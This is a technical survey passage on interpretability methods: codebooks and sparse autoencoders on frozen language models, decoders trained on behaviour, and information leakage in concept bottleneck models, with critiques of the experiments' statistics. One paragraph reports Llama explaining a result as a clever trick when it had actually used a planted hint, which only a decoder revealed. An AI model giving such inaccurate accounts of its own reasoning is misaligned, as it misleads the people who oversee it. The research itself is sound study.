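
where ĥ is the decoder's output. The second term keeps the encoder's outputs near their codes, and each code moves towards the average of the outputs assigned to it. At 500,000 tokens, VQLC needed 2.5 GB of memory and K-means clustering needed 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering, which compares every pair of tokens, had already reached 229 GB at 200,000.

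To test whether a code matters, Yu and colleagues average the encoded states assigned to it, scale this average to a unit vector u, and remove that direction from the state that determines the model's answer:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

They then measured the change in the model's confidence in its answer. For Llama-2-7B judging whether comments were toxic, removing a VQLC direction changed confidence by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for K-means. VQLC had the largest effect in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, although K-means had a slightly larger effect with Qwen on news (0.203 against 0.195). The effects were much larger in RoBERTa, at 0.47 to 0.73. Yu and colleagues had finetuned RoBERTa on each task before freezing it, so its last layer already separated the classes.

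This test uses the model's own output but does not check what the code means. An average of similar states can point in nearly the same direction as the states. If the state is (4, 1) and the code's average is (4, 0), the edit leaves (0, 1) and removes almost everything the states in that group share. The model's confidence may fall even if a name such as "oil prices" describes only a small part of what the edit removed.

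The same problem affects the comparison with SAEs. On movie reviews, removing a VQLC direction from Qwen3.5-2B changed confidence by 0.296, compared with 0.058 for a direction based on the strongest SAE feature. But an SAE describes a state as a sum of many features, so a single feature should account for less of the state than a code that stands for all of it. Yu and colleagues present the SAE as a complementary method, not a direct competitor.

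An earlier method from the same group, CLVQ-VAE, is designed to find codes that persist across layers. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) assign codes to states from layer 8 and train a decoder to predict the states at layer 12. During training, they sample from the five nearest codes, favoring closer ones, so that more of the codebook is used. The decoder also receives the states that the codes replace. Information can therefore bypass the codes, much as it can bypass concepts through a residual channel, so a good prediction of layer 12 does not show that the codes carry what the model needs.

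Garg and colleagues remove a code's direction from the layer-8 state that represents the whole sentence. They then give the edited state to a separate classifier trained on unedited states, rather than to the rest of the model, so the test shows whether the direction matters to that classifier. On movie reviews with RoBERTa, removing a CLVQ-VAE direction lowered accuracy to 7.8%, while removing a cluster direction lowered it to 63%. Removing a direction from a codebook fitted to layer 8 alone lowered it to 9.5%, so reading across layers added little in this case. On toxic comments with RoBERTa, removing a direction found by ordinary clustering lowered accuracy more than removing a CLVQ-VAE direction.

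If the edit had erased the sentiment, the classifier would have been right about half of the time, because the task has two classes. Its 7.8% accuracy means that the edited states still separate positive from negative reviews, but on the wrong sides of the classifier's boundary. Lower accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of how much information the edit removed.

Liu applies a codebook to a frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, and calls this passive quantization because the encoder cannot adapt to the codes. The encoder turns each clip into 1,568 vectors. A small trained layer projects them to fewer dimensions, each vector receives one of eight codes, and the most common code becomes the clip's symbol. Liu compared the symbols for three pairs of activities and reports a significant difference for each pair. However, the same symbol was the most common in every activity, including all archery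 clips and 90% of bowling clips.

The dataset had at most ten clips per activity, so that difference comes from a single clip. If each clip counts once, comparing one in ten with none in ten gives a p-value of about 0.3, not the 0.0001 that Liu reports. Even the clearest contrast, between archery and marching, then has a p-value of about 0.17. Liu also does not test whether the codes affect anything the encoder is used for. The argument about attribution may be sound, but this experiment adds little evidence that a frozen model contains discrete symbols.

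### Training the reader on behaviour

A codebook or standard SAE learns whatever helps to rebuild the hidden state, and some of that may not matter to the model. Two methods address this by training the reader on behaviour, while leaving the model frozen. The SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained in 2024 were an early example. They kept a standard SAE's sparsity penalty, φ‖z‖₁, but replaced the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² with the divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities, y, and its probabilities when it receives ĥ instead of h, ŷ:

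L_output = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

The version that also penalises changes in later layers adds one term:

L_later = L_output + (β/n) Σ ‖hₖ − ĥₖ‖²

The sum runs over the n later layers, and β sets its weight.

The model that has state (a, b) but uses only a to choose between "is" and "are" shows why the losses select different features. Suppose b, which marks questions, is now +3 or −3 while a is still +1 or −1, and a reader can keep only one number and must set the other to zero. Keeping a gives a reconstruction error of 9, while keeping b gives an error of 1, so the standard loss selects b. But for a plural subject, keeping only b lowers the probability of "are" from 0.88 to 0.5, a KL divergence of about 0.43. Keeping a leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the output loss selects a.

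Braun and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small, where a standard SAE had hundreds of features for something that made almost no difference to the output. Before layer 10, the direction along which hidden states vary most mainly separates the first token of a text, and to a lesser extent end-of-text markers, from everything else. One group of features that point away from this direction included 593 from the standard SAE and 2 from the SAE trained with L_later. When they replaced the value along this direction with values from other texts, at every position except the first, the model's output changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variation.

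The training loss can also change how specific an SAE's features are. At layer 6, the standard SAE had separate features for "led by", "killed by" and "directed by", while the SAE trained on the model's output had features that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. The output-trained SAE used about 15,000 features over the whole dataset, compared with about 26,000 for the standard one, and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. It took two to three and a half times as long to train.

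Huang and colleagues go further by training their Predictive Concept Decoders on later text. They split web passages into segments of 16 tokens and give Llama the first two. The encoder reads Llama's hidden states for the second segment and compresses each state h to

E(h) = W_emb TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc computes the concepts' strengths, TopK keeps the 16 largest, and W_emb turns them back into a vector. The decoder D then predicts the third segment, s₁ to s₁₆, from these vectors. The main loss is

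L = −Σ log p_D(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(h₁), …, E(h₁₆))

and an extra term keeps rarely used concepts from dropping out altogether.

The segment s is the actual continuation of the web page, not Llama's prediction of it, so a concept can help the decoder predict s even if Llama doesn't use that concept. In the verb example, b has no effect on the verb, but it could be more useful to the decoder than a because a question is likely to end in a question mark. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

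When Huang and colleagues replaced their jointly trained encoder with a frozen SAE, the decoder did poorly on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user's age or gender. With the jointly trained encoder, the decoder eventually did about as well as one that received the full hidden states. It is less clear that joint training helps people who want to read the concepts themselves. With enough training data, standard SAEs with 50 active features scored higher than the jointly trained encoder on how well a feature's description predicts when it is active. The SAE also found more features that directly described a known concept when the team added that concept to Llama's hidden states.

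*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a forum post about the method, says that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. On that view, the decoder is only a rough stand-in for a human reader. These results show that what suits the decoder may not suit a person.

The decoder can reveal information that is missing from Llama's own answers. In one test, the team asked Llama for a large prime number and included the answer in the prompt as a secret hint. When the team then asked whether Llama had taken a shortcut, Llama's answers tended to describe a clever mathematical trick, while the decoder's answers were more likely to mention the hint. The decoder performed best when the team removed the concept bottleneck at test time, but then nobody could trace its answers to a short list of concepts.

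Liu objects to decoders of this kind because a language model attached to another model can produce a plausible description from its own knowledge. For example, in explaining why Llama refuses harmful requests, the decoder cited legal liability about half of the time, although Llama usually cites the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as independent support, but that description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active on many harmless requests too.

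They have better evidence for their explanation of an arithmetic mistake. When Llama says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, concepts related to dates are among the most active over 90% of the time. Meng and colleagues (2024) had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected such errors. That intervention provides causal evidence for the explanation, which agreement between the decoder and the encoder cannot.

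### The assumptions a reader brings

One objection to all of these methods is that each can find only the structure its design allows. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for SAEs. In a standard SAE, a feature is active when w·h + b is positive, meaning the hidden state h lies on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model stores low, medium and high prices as the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A single feature can be active for 3 alone or for both 2 and 3, but not for 2 alone. JumpReLU SAEs have the same limitation.

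A top-k SAE is more flexible in this respect because it keeps only the strongest features for each input, but it assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also keeps the same number of features for every input, which is a poor fit if some concepts take up one direction and others take up more, as the days of the week do when a model arranges them in a circle. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that did not match their assumptions, both in artificial data and in activations from real models. Their new type of SAE, SpaDE, recovered some of these concepts.

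Choices that look minor can matter as much. In Garg and colleagues' test on movie reviews, which used the same RoBERTa model throughout, removing a feature's direction left the classifier's accuracy at 23% with an SAE of 2,048 features and at 87% with one of 4,096. In an earlier version of Liu's experiment, averaging the vectors within each time step before assigning codes erased the difference between archery and bowling.

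Both the model and the reader can hold information about a concept even when the reader has no single feature for it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes this point about concepts for which no feature is active on every example. If one feature is active on half of all five-star reviews and another on the other half, the two together identify "five stars" even though no single feature stands for it.

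The best reply to the objection is that researchers can change the reader without changing the frozen model. They can fit a standard SAE, a top-k SAE and a codebook to the same hidden states, see which findings appear with all three, and test those by intervening on the original model. Built-in concepts rest on assumptions too. Those in Steerling-8B depend on a particular library of names, a limited number of active concepts and a sum of fixed directions, and testing a different choice means training another model.

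However, a mistaken assumption has different consequences in the two cases. A model that computes its output as a sum over concepts works that way even if the concepts' names are wrong, whereas a frozen model that a reader describes as such a sum may work in some other way. Agreement between readers is good evidence for that description only if the readers make different assumptions. A standard SAE and a JumpReLU SAE, for example, could both miss the medium prices because they share an assumption.

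## The case that trained concepts can mislead too

Training a model to compute through a concept guarantees that the concept's score is part of the computation, but the score can still leak information about things other than that concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. If the "tumour grade" score comes to encode signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also overwrites those signs, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to grade.

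### How a tone score comes to carry the topic

Joint training of a concept bottleneck minimises

λ × concept loss + task loss

where the task loss is the one for the final answer and λ sets the weight of the concept labels. Neither loss penalises a score for carrying extra information as such.

Suppose a model has to sort reviews into films and restaurants, half of them in each group, using only the concept "positive tone". Positive tone is equally common in both groups, so knowing a review's true tone doesn't help with the task. The network might still learn the following scores.

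| Review | True tone | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Positive, restaurant | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Negative, film | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Negative, restaurant | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Every score falls on the correct side of 0.5, so the model detects tone with 100% accuracy. But a classifier that can apply several cut-offs to the score also identifies every topic correctly, because a score of 0.9 or 0.4 always means the topic is a film.

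Training can favour this solution because its total loss can be lower. With the usual cross-entropy loss, these scores have an average concept loss of 0.31. A network that gives 0.9 to every positive review and 0.1 to every negative one has a concept loss of only 0.11, but its classifier can only guess the topic, so its task loss is 0.69. The leaking network's task loss can approach zero, so its total loss can be lower whenever λ is below about 3.4. Raising λ above that does not necessarily stop the leak, because the network can move the scores closer together. Using 0.90 and 0.88 for the positive reviews, and 0.12 and 0.10 for the negative ones, adds only about 0.01 to the concept loss, and a classifier with large enough weights can still separate them.

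Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.6, so the classifier can again only guess. But information can still leak through which reviews receive a 1. Suppose 20 of every 100 reviews have a mixed tone, and joint training leads the network to round the mixed film reviews up and the mixed restaurant reviews down. Of the 50 reviews with a score of 1, 30 are now about films. A classifier that answers "film" for every 1 and "restaurant" for every 0 is right 60% of the time. This advantage is small for one concept, but a model with a hundred concepts can combine many of them.

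### Which losses reach the concept layer

A network learns by following gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change a loss. Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced three ways to train a concept bottleneck that differ in which gradients reach the concept layer and in what the classifier learns from.

| Training | Gradients that reach the concept layer | Input to the classifier during training |
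|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept loss | True concept labels |
| Sequential | Concept loss, after which the layer is frozen | The concept layer's scores |
| Joint | Concept loss and task loss | The concept layer's scores, as they change |

Sequential training, unlike independent training, lets the classifier learn that concept scores of 0.9 and 0.6 mean different things, even though the task loss never changes the concept layer. For example, if film reviewers are blunter than restaurant reviewers, a detector trained only on tone may give film reviews more extreme scores. A classifier trained on those scores can learn to use that difference between topics.

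Researchers noticed these problems soon after concept bottlenecks became popular. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with identifying leakage, which appeared under joint training even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated. Parisini and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that sequential models leak about as much as joint ones. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found that concept scores were affected by irrelevant background as well as by the part of the image the concept described.

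More recently, in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used sequential training as a control to check that their bird classifier did not depend on leakage. They blocked the task loss from reaching the concept layer. With all 112 concepts, accuracy was 73.75%, compared with 73.20% for the joint version. Evidently, the model could do well without task gradients in its concept layer. But its classifier uses unrounded scores, so the control does not rule out the kind of leakage that sequential training allows.

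Training can also block some gradients and not others. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the concept and label losses update the whole network, while a penalty on the concepts' entropy (a measure of how much they vary) updates only the small networks above the image encoder. Blocking the penalty's gradient from the encoder greatly improved both concept and label prediction. Calling a model "jointly trained" therefore does not fully describe what shaped its concepts.

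### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a model's scores with the true concept labels. Their concept-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true label and y the final answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information I is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the review example, the true tone reveals nothing about the topic and the score reveals it completely, so CTL is 1. After simple rounding it is 0. Inter-concept leakage (ICL) makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts, measuring how much more one predicted concept reveals about another than the true labels would.

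A swap test checks whether leakage affects predictions by replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones and measuring the existing classifier's accuracy. Parisini and colleagues subtract that accuracy from the accuracy of a new classifier trained on true concepts. The table shows this gap for pairs of models trained on three artificial datasets. Some models pass probabilities to the classifier, and others pass logits, which can take any value.

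| Dataset | Scores and λ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Gap after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (numbers) | Probabilities, 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Logits, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | Probabilities, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
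| 3dshapes | Probabilities, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

The models in each pair score equally well on the usual measures, but on 3dshapes, correcting the concepts severely damages one and does not harm the other. High concept accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept represents only what it is named for. Across eight dataset settings, the correlation between CTL and the gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

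A model can pass the swap test and still leak. In the review example, the original classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% after the swap, but a new classifier trained on the true tone would also score 50%, so the gap between the two is zero. The leakage scores, CTL and ICL, can also miss leakage because each covers only one concept or one pair at a time. Suppose two concepts each have a score of 0.8 or 0.9, and their scores are equal for films and different for restaurants. Neither concept's score alone predicts the topic or the other concept's score, so CTL and ICL can both be zero, even though the two concept scores together identify the topic.

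Errors in the concept labels can cause false alarms. If annotators overlook some red beaks, their labels predict the species less well than the beaks themselves do. A network that detects every red beak then has a positive CTL even though it encodes nothing else. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy and missing labels among the problems of CUB and of CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews. CUB appears in 72 of the 123 papers they reviewed.

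Parisini and colleagues also changed the training conditions to find out what causes leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear classifier when the answer was a nonlinear function of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. A higher λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and values of about 10 or more could prevent the model from learning the task. Missing concepts are especially relevant to language models, because their concept lists are never complete.

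### Leakage in text classifiers

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage in models that read text. Their model, f-CBM, adds a leakage penalty to joint training. For each concept, the penalty is the square of an estimate of the difference that CTL measures. Squaring it discourages the score from carrying either more or less information about the answer than the true concept does.

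f-CBM also has a more flexible classifier, which learns a curve for each pair of concept and class and adds up the results. A reader can still plot how "championships" affects the score for sports news, but the relation no longer has to be a straight line. This addresses the problem of a classifier too simple for the task.

The table compares f-CBM with three other bottlenecks on two text datasets, AG News and DBpedia (a set of encyclopedia entries). The label-free model is trained jointly to match the pattern of automatically generated concept scores. CT-CBM uses a selected set of concepts. During training only, it also uses a residual connection meant to absorb information the concepts miss. Models in the same column share a backbone, which has 110 million parameters for AG News and 395 million for DBpedia.

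| Model | AG News accuracy | AG News CTL | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 90.6% | – | 99.3% | – |
| Independent | 86.6% | 0.028 | 98.1% | 0.042 |
| Label-free | 91.0% | 0.212 | 99.3% | 0.317 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 | 99.0% | 0.089 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 | 98.9% | 0.007 |

The published results for the other two combinations of backbone and dataset warrant more caution. On AG News with the larger backbone, the independent model has a CTL of 0.922, which is very different from its other results. On DBpedia with the smaller backbone, the independent model's four figures are identical to those for a different dataset.

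Independent training leaks little but lowers accuracy on AG News by four percentage points. f-CBM leaks less and matches the accuracy of the model without a bottleneck. But f-CBM was trained to reduce an estimate of CTL, so its low CTL is partly to be expected. The swap test is a separate check. On N24News, a set of news articles with photographs, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as the team replaced predicted concepts with reference values. The independent model's accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly, while CT-CBM's fell.

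The concept "athletic performance" in N24News shows the penalty's effect. Early in training, its scores were highest for sports articles, as they should be, but also differed between food, music and technology articles. Later, the scores for those three topics nearly merged. In a separate comparison on this dataset, adding the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%.

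The reference values on N24News come from other models, which measure how similar an article and its photograph are to each concept's name. If these similarity scores already carry irrelevant information about the topic, neither CTL nor the swap test will show it. CTL and ICL also depend on how researchers estimate information and define the reference concepts, so the figures for f-CBM are not comparable with those from Parisini and colleagues' experiments.

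### Concept bottlenecks in large language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of CB-LLM, one for classifying text and one for generating it. For classification, ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a sentence-embedding model scores how well each concept fits each text. The team trains the language model and a concept layer to match these scores, then trains a linear classifier on the concept layer's output. Because these steps are sequential, the task loss does not reach the concept layer.

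The class label also enters when the team corrects mistakes in the automatic scores. They set a concept to zero whenever ChatGPT listed it under a different class from the text's. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that praises the lobster but calls it overpriced gets a zero for that concept. The concept layer therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". If a researcher calculated CTL with the corrected scores as the reference, this extra information would not count as leakage.

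The correction raised accuracy on AG News from 90.1% to 94.5%, close to the 95.1% of an ordinary finetuned model. Some of the gain may come from removing real errors and some from adding the answer to the concept scores. Human raters rated how well each concept matched the texts on which it was most active at an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier method. Checking only those texts would not reveal the problem with a positive review that mentions high prices.

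In a test on Yelp reviews, removing the concept "overpriced" changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews did say something was overpriced. This suggests that the concept largely does what its name implies, but may also affect some reviews that don't complain about price.

The generating model is based on Llama 3 8B and trained jointly. Its concept layer sits beside a layer of unsupervised units, and a final linear layer predicts the next token from both. The unsupervised units could therefore carry all the information about "sports", leaving the sports concept with no effect on the text. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train an adversary, a linear classifier, to predict the concept from the unsupervised units alone, while training those units to make its predictions uniform. They discard the adversary after training.

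To test steering, they set one concept to 100 and the others to zero, generated text without a prompt, and had a separate classifier check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. The table gives the success rate and the perplexity. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Success with adversary | Success without | Perplexity with adversary | Perplexity without |
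|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 59.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 12.4 |
| AG News | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| DBpedia | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 35.1 |

The adversary made steering much more reliable. It raised perplexity only slightly, except on SST2, where perplexity almost doubled. The concept layer in all of these models detected a text's class with at least 94% accuracy, with or without the adversary, so accurate detection did not guarantee that the concept strongly influenced the generated text.

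The adversary keeps concept information out of the unsupervised units, but does not keep other information out of the concept units. The token loss still trains the concept layer, so the "sports" unit could also carry information about writing style, for example. The experiment also used very few concepts, only the classes of each dataset (four for AG News), so its success may not extend to thousands of overlapping concepts.

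### The price of other remedies

Hard concepts, which pass only 0 or 1 to the classifier, are the simplest remedy. Parisini and colleagues use the term for independently trained models with binary concepts, and found leakage scores close to zero for these. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses it for a model trained with a task loss that can still affect the concept layer. That model averages the classifier's predictions over the possible combinations of binary concepts, weighted by their probabilities, so a concept probability of 0.9 can produce a different answer from one of 0.6 even though the classifier receives only 0s and 1s.

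In Park's experiments, changing from soft to hard concepts lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on CUB and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Park's own model also uses binary concepts but accounts for which ones tend to occur together, such as a black crown and a black throat. It reached 72.4% on CUB and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. Some of the accuracy lost with hard concepts may therefore come from treating them as unrelated, which a model can correct without using soft scores.

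A side channel, such as Steerling-8B's residual channel, instead carries the missing information separately. Havasi and colleagues (2022) proposed one for concept bottlenecks. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. The first is information about the answer beyond what the concepts contain, which can be useful if the concepts are incomplete and the model controls it well. The second is information that one concept carries about another, which is always undesirable.

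The drawback of a side channel is that predictions can bypass the named concepts, and having one does not guarantee that those concepts are clean. CT-CBM had a side channel during training but still had the highest CTL of the four bottlenecks on AG News.

Showing the model true concept values during training has a less obvious drawback. Parisini and colleagues studied it in concept embedding models, which compute two vectors from the input for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's probability. Training sometimes sets that probability to its true value so that the model responds better to human corrections. The classifier then receives only the vector that matches the truth, and training can store extra information about the answer in that vector. When a person later corrects the concept, accuracy rises partly because the correction selects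 the vector with this extra information.

Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets. For these models, a good result in the swap test can be a sign of leakage. Steerling-8B's teacher forcing also uses true values, but each of its concepts has a single vector that does not depend on the input, so leakage cannot occur in this way.

### Concept bottlenecks on a frozen backbone

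Researchers can also build a concept bottleneck on a frozen network. They find a direction for each concept, for instance by subtracting the average hidden state of examples without the concept from that of examples with it. They then score each example along these directions and train a classifier on the scores. Rocchi and colleagues describe a variant that also gives the classifier the original hidden state, which preserves accuracy but lets the classifier bypass the concepts.

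Freezing the network stops the task loss from changing its hidden states, but the concept scores can still contain far more information than their names suggest. Suppose the hidden state is (a, b), and two "concepts" have the arbitrary directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their scores are a + b and a − b. Half their sum is a and half their difference is b, so the classifier can recover the whole state whatever the concepts are called.

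Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that this also works for much larger networks. If the hidden states lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m or more random directions are almost always enough to reconstruct them. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than ones with the same number of random directions.

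Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found the same problem in designs with a linear concept layer W_c and a linear classifier W_f. The output for a hidden state h is W_f W_c h, so the two layers are equivalent to one linear classifier applied to h. Such a model scored over 85% on a set of 100 kinds of object, whether its concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept layer so that the two matrices no longer merge into one, but the concept scores remain continuous and can still leak information.

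High accuracy therefore provides little evidence about the meaning of post-hoc concepts. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 86.97% over 11 image tasks, compared with 87.38% for a classifier that reads the frozen hidden state directly. The paper's model discards the residual, so the whole prediction passes through the concepts. But Gong, Zhang and Dou choose those concepts to reconstruct the hidden state as well as possible, which would help accuracy even if some of the names were wrong.

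Schmalwasser and colleagues designed a more informative test with pictures of simple shapes in 36 classes, each defined by a shape, a colour and a texture. They compared a classifier trained on the concept scores with a fixed rule that gives the correct class when the concepts are correct. Unlike the fixed rule, the trained classifier can adapt to wrong or leaky concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
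|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows use labels generated by vision models. Random errors did little harm because they largely cancelled out in training, but systematic errors, such as labelling a boat wherever there is water, did not cancel out. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, and its bottleneck did barely better than chance (3%) under the fixed rule, even though its concept accuracy was 85%.

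Schmalwasser and colleagues propose using the correlation between labelling errors and the hidden states as a warning sign for such cases. But Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation of the three vision models, so anyone choosing labels by this measure alone would have picked Grounding DINO's, which led to the worst result.

Inaccuracy and leakage are separate problems in a concept score. A "red" score that detects orange is wrong but may carry no extra information, while a score that detects red perfectly may also carry information about shape. Freezing the network prevents neither problem. Parisini and colleagues expect bottlenecks built on frozen vision-language models to behave like other sequential models, and therefore to leak about as much as joint models.

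None of these experiments tests that prediction directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues froze all of their backbones, Moreau and colleagues finetuned theirs, and the two teams used different concepts and measures. A direct test would train the same bottleneck on the same labels with a frozen and an unfrozen backbone, then compare CTL, ICL and accuracy after swapping in the true concepts. The unfrozen model would need both a joint and a sequential version. If only the joint version leaked more than the frozen model, the task loss would be the likely cause. If the sequential version also leaked more, retraining the backbone on the concept labels would be part of the cause.

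## Whether training around a discrete bottleneck changes the codes

In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues ran a version of the frozen-backbone comparison with codebooks in place of named concepts. They finetuned pretrained language models around codebooks and, as a control, fitted codebooks to the same models with the weights frozen. Even the finetuned models had therefore first learned to predict text without codes.

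### How codebook features work

Each attention step in a transformer has several heads, which separately gather information from other tokens. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook, usually of 10,000 codes, on the output of each head, each feedforward step, or both. The codebook replaces an output vector a with C(a), the sum of the k codes with the highest cosine similarity to a, and the model adds C(a) to the hidden state. The codes therefore restrict only what a step adds to the hidden state. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the feedforward steps still add continuous vectors, which bypass the codes.

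Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + λ‖C(a) − a‖²

The first term rewards correct predictions of the next token. The second keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace, with λ set to 1. Without the second term, the codes can grow very long, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (100, 0) are equally similar to the vector (3, 1). The second term updates only the codes, because letting it change the rest of the network damaged the model's abilities.

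A small change in a usually does not change which code is chosen, so the true gradient is zero and earlier layers would learn nothing from the result. The straight-through estimator avoids this by passing gradients backwards as if a had not been replaced. If an output closer to (0, 1) would improve the prediction, the earlier layers learn to move a towards (0, 1), and the chosen codes move as well. Codes that were not chosen receive no gradient. The network can thus learn to produce vectors that a few codes can replace, which a frozen network cannot do.

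### How much a code can carry

One code out of 10,000 carries at most log₂ 10,000 bits, or about 13.3. Eight codes out of 10,000 carry up to 91 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose them. A vector of 128 activations stored at four bits each can carry 512 bits.

These limits apply to a single codebook. The largest model in the study has 16 attention heads per layer, each with its own codebook and eight active codes, so the heads in one layer can together pass on up to 1,456 bits per token. Their combined output has 1,024 entries, which would hold 4,096 bits at four bits each. The bottleneck is still tight, but much looser than the figure for one code suggests.

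A small capacity does not make a code meaningful. With 10,000 codes, a network could assign one to every combination of 100 topics and 100 writing styles, and each code would represent two unrelated facts. The capacity is the same whether or not the network is frozen, but a finetuned network can adjust to losing the information that the codes leave out.

### The frozen-model control

In the control, Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codebooks, either on the next-token loss or on reconstruction alone. They also trained the whole network, including the codebooks, from random weights. The table gives next-token accuracy for the two text models, TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), and the share of correct transitions for a model of a state machine. All of these models have codebooks only on the attention heads.

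| What was trained | TinyStories, 1 layer | State machine, 4 layers | WikiText-103, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network and codebooks | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Random network and codebooks | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Codebooks only, next-token loss | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Codebooks only, reconstruction | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

Codebooks fitted by reconstruction to a frozen model did much worse on all three tasks than codebooks trained jointly with the model. Some of the gap on TinyStories comes from finetuning, which raised the accuracy of the model without codebooks from 56.2% to 59.3%. On that task, frozen-model codebooks lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points relative to the original model, and jointly trained ones lowered it by 1.4 points relative to the finetuned model.

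Better settings might narrow the gap further, because Tamkin and colleagues did not tune each variant exhaustively. Oddly, on TinyStories, codebooks trained to predict the next token were worse at that task than codebooks trained only to reconstruct vectors.

The control measures only performance, not whether the frozen model's codes are less readable or less useful for steering. Codes can lose much of the information a model needs and still be readable, and codebooks fitted only to frozen states, such as those of Garg and colleagues, yield codes that track the labels of texts. The 24-layer model also runs with 384 codebooks at once, so their errors can accumulate, but reading a single layer does not require replacing anything in the model.

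The control is therefore good evidence that finetuning changes the network, because replacing vectors with a few codes hurts the ordinary model's performance more than it hurts the finetuned model's. Whether finetuning also gives the codes clearer meanings is a separate question, best examined on a task with known answers.

### A task with 100 known states

The state machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each leads to 10 others with equal probability. The model reads a sequence such as 18, 00, 39 one digit at a time, so it has to combine two digits to identify a state. Its hidden state has 128 entries.

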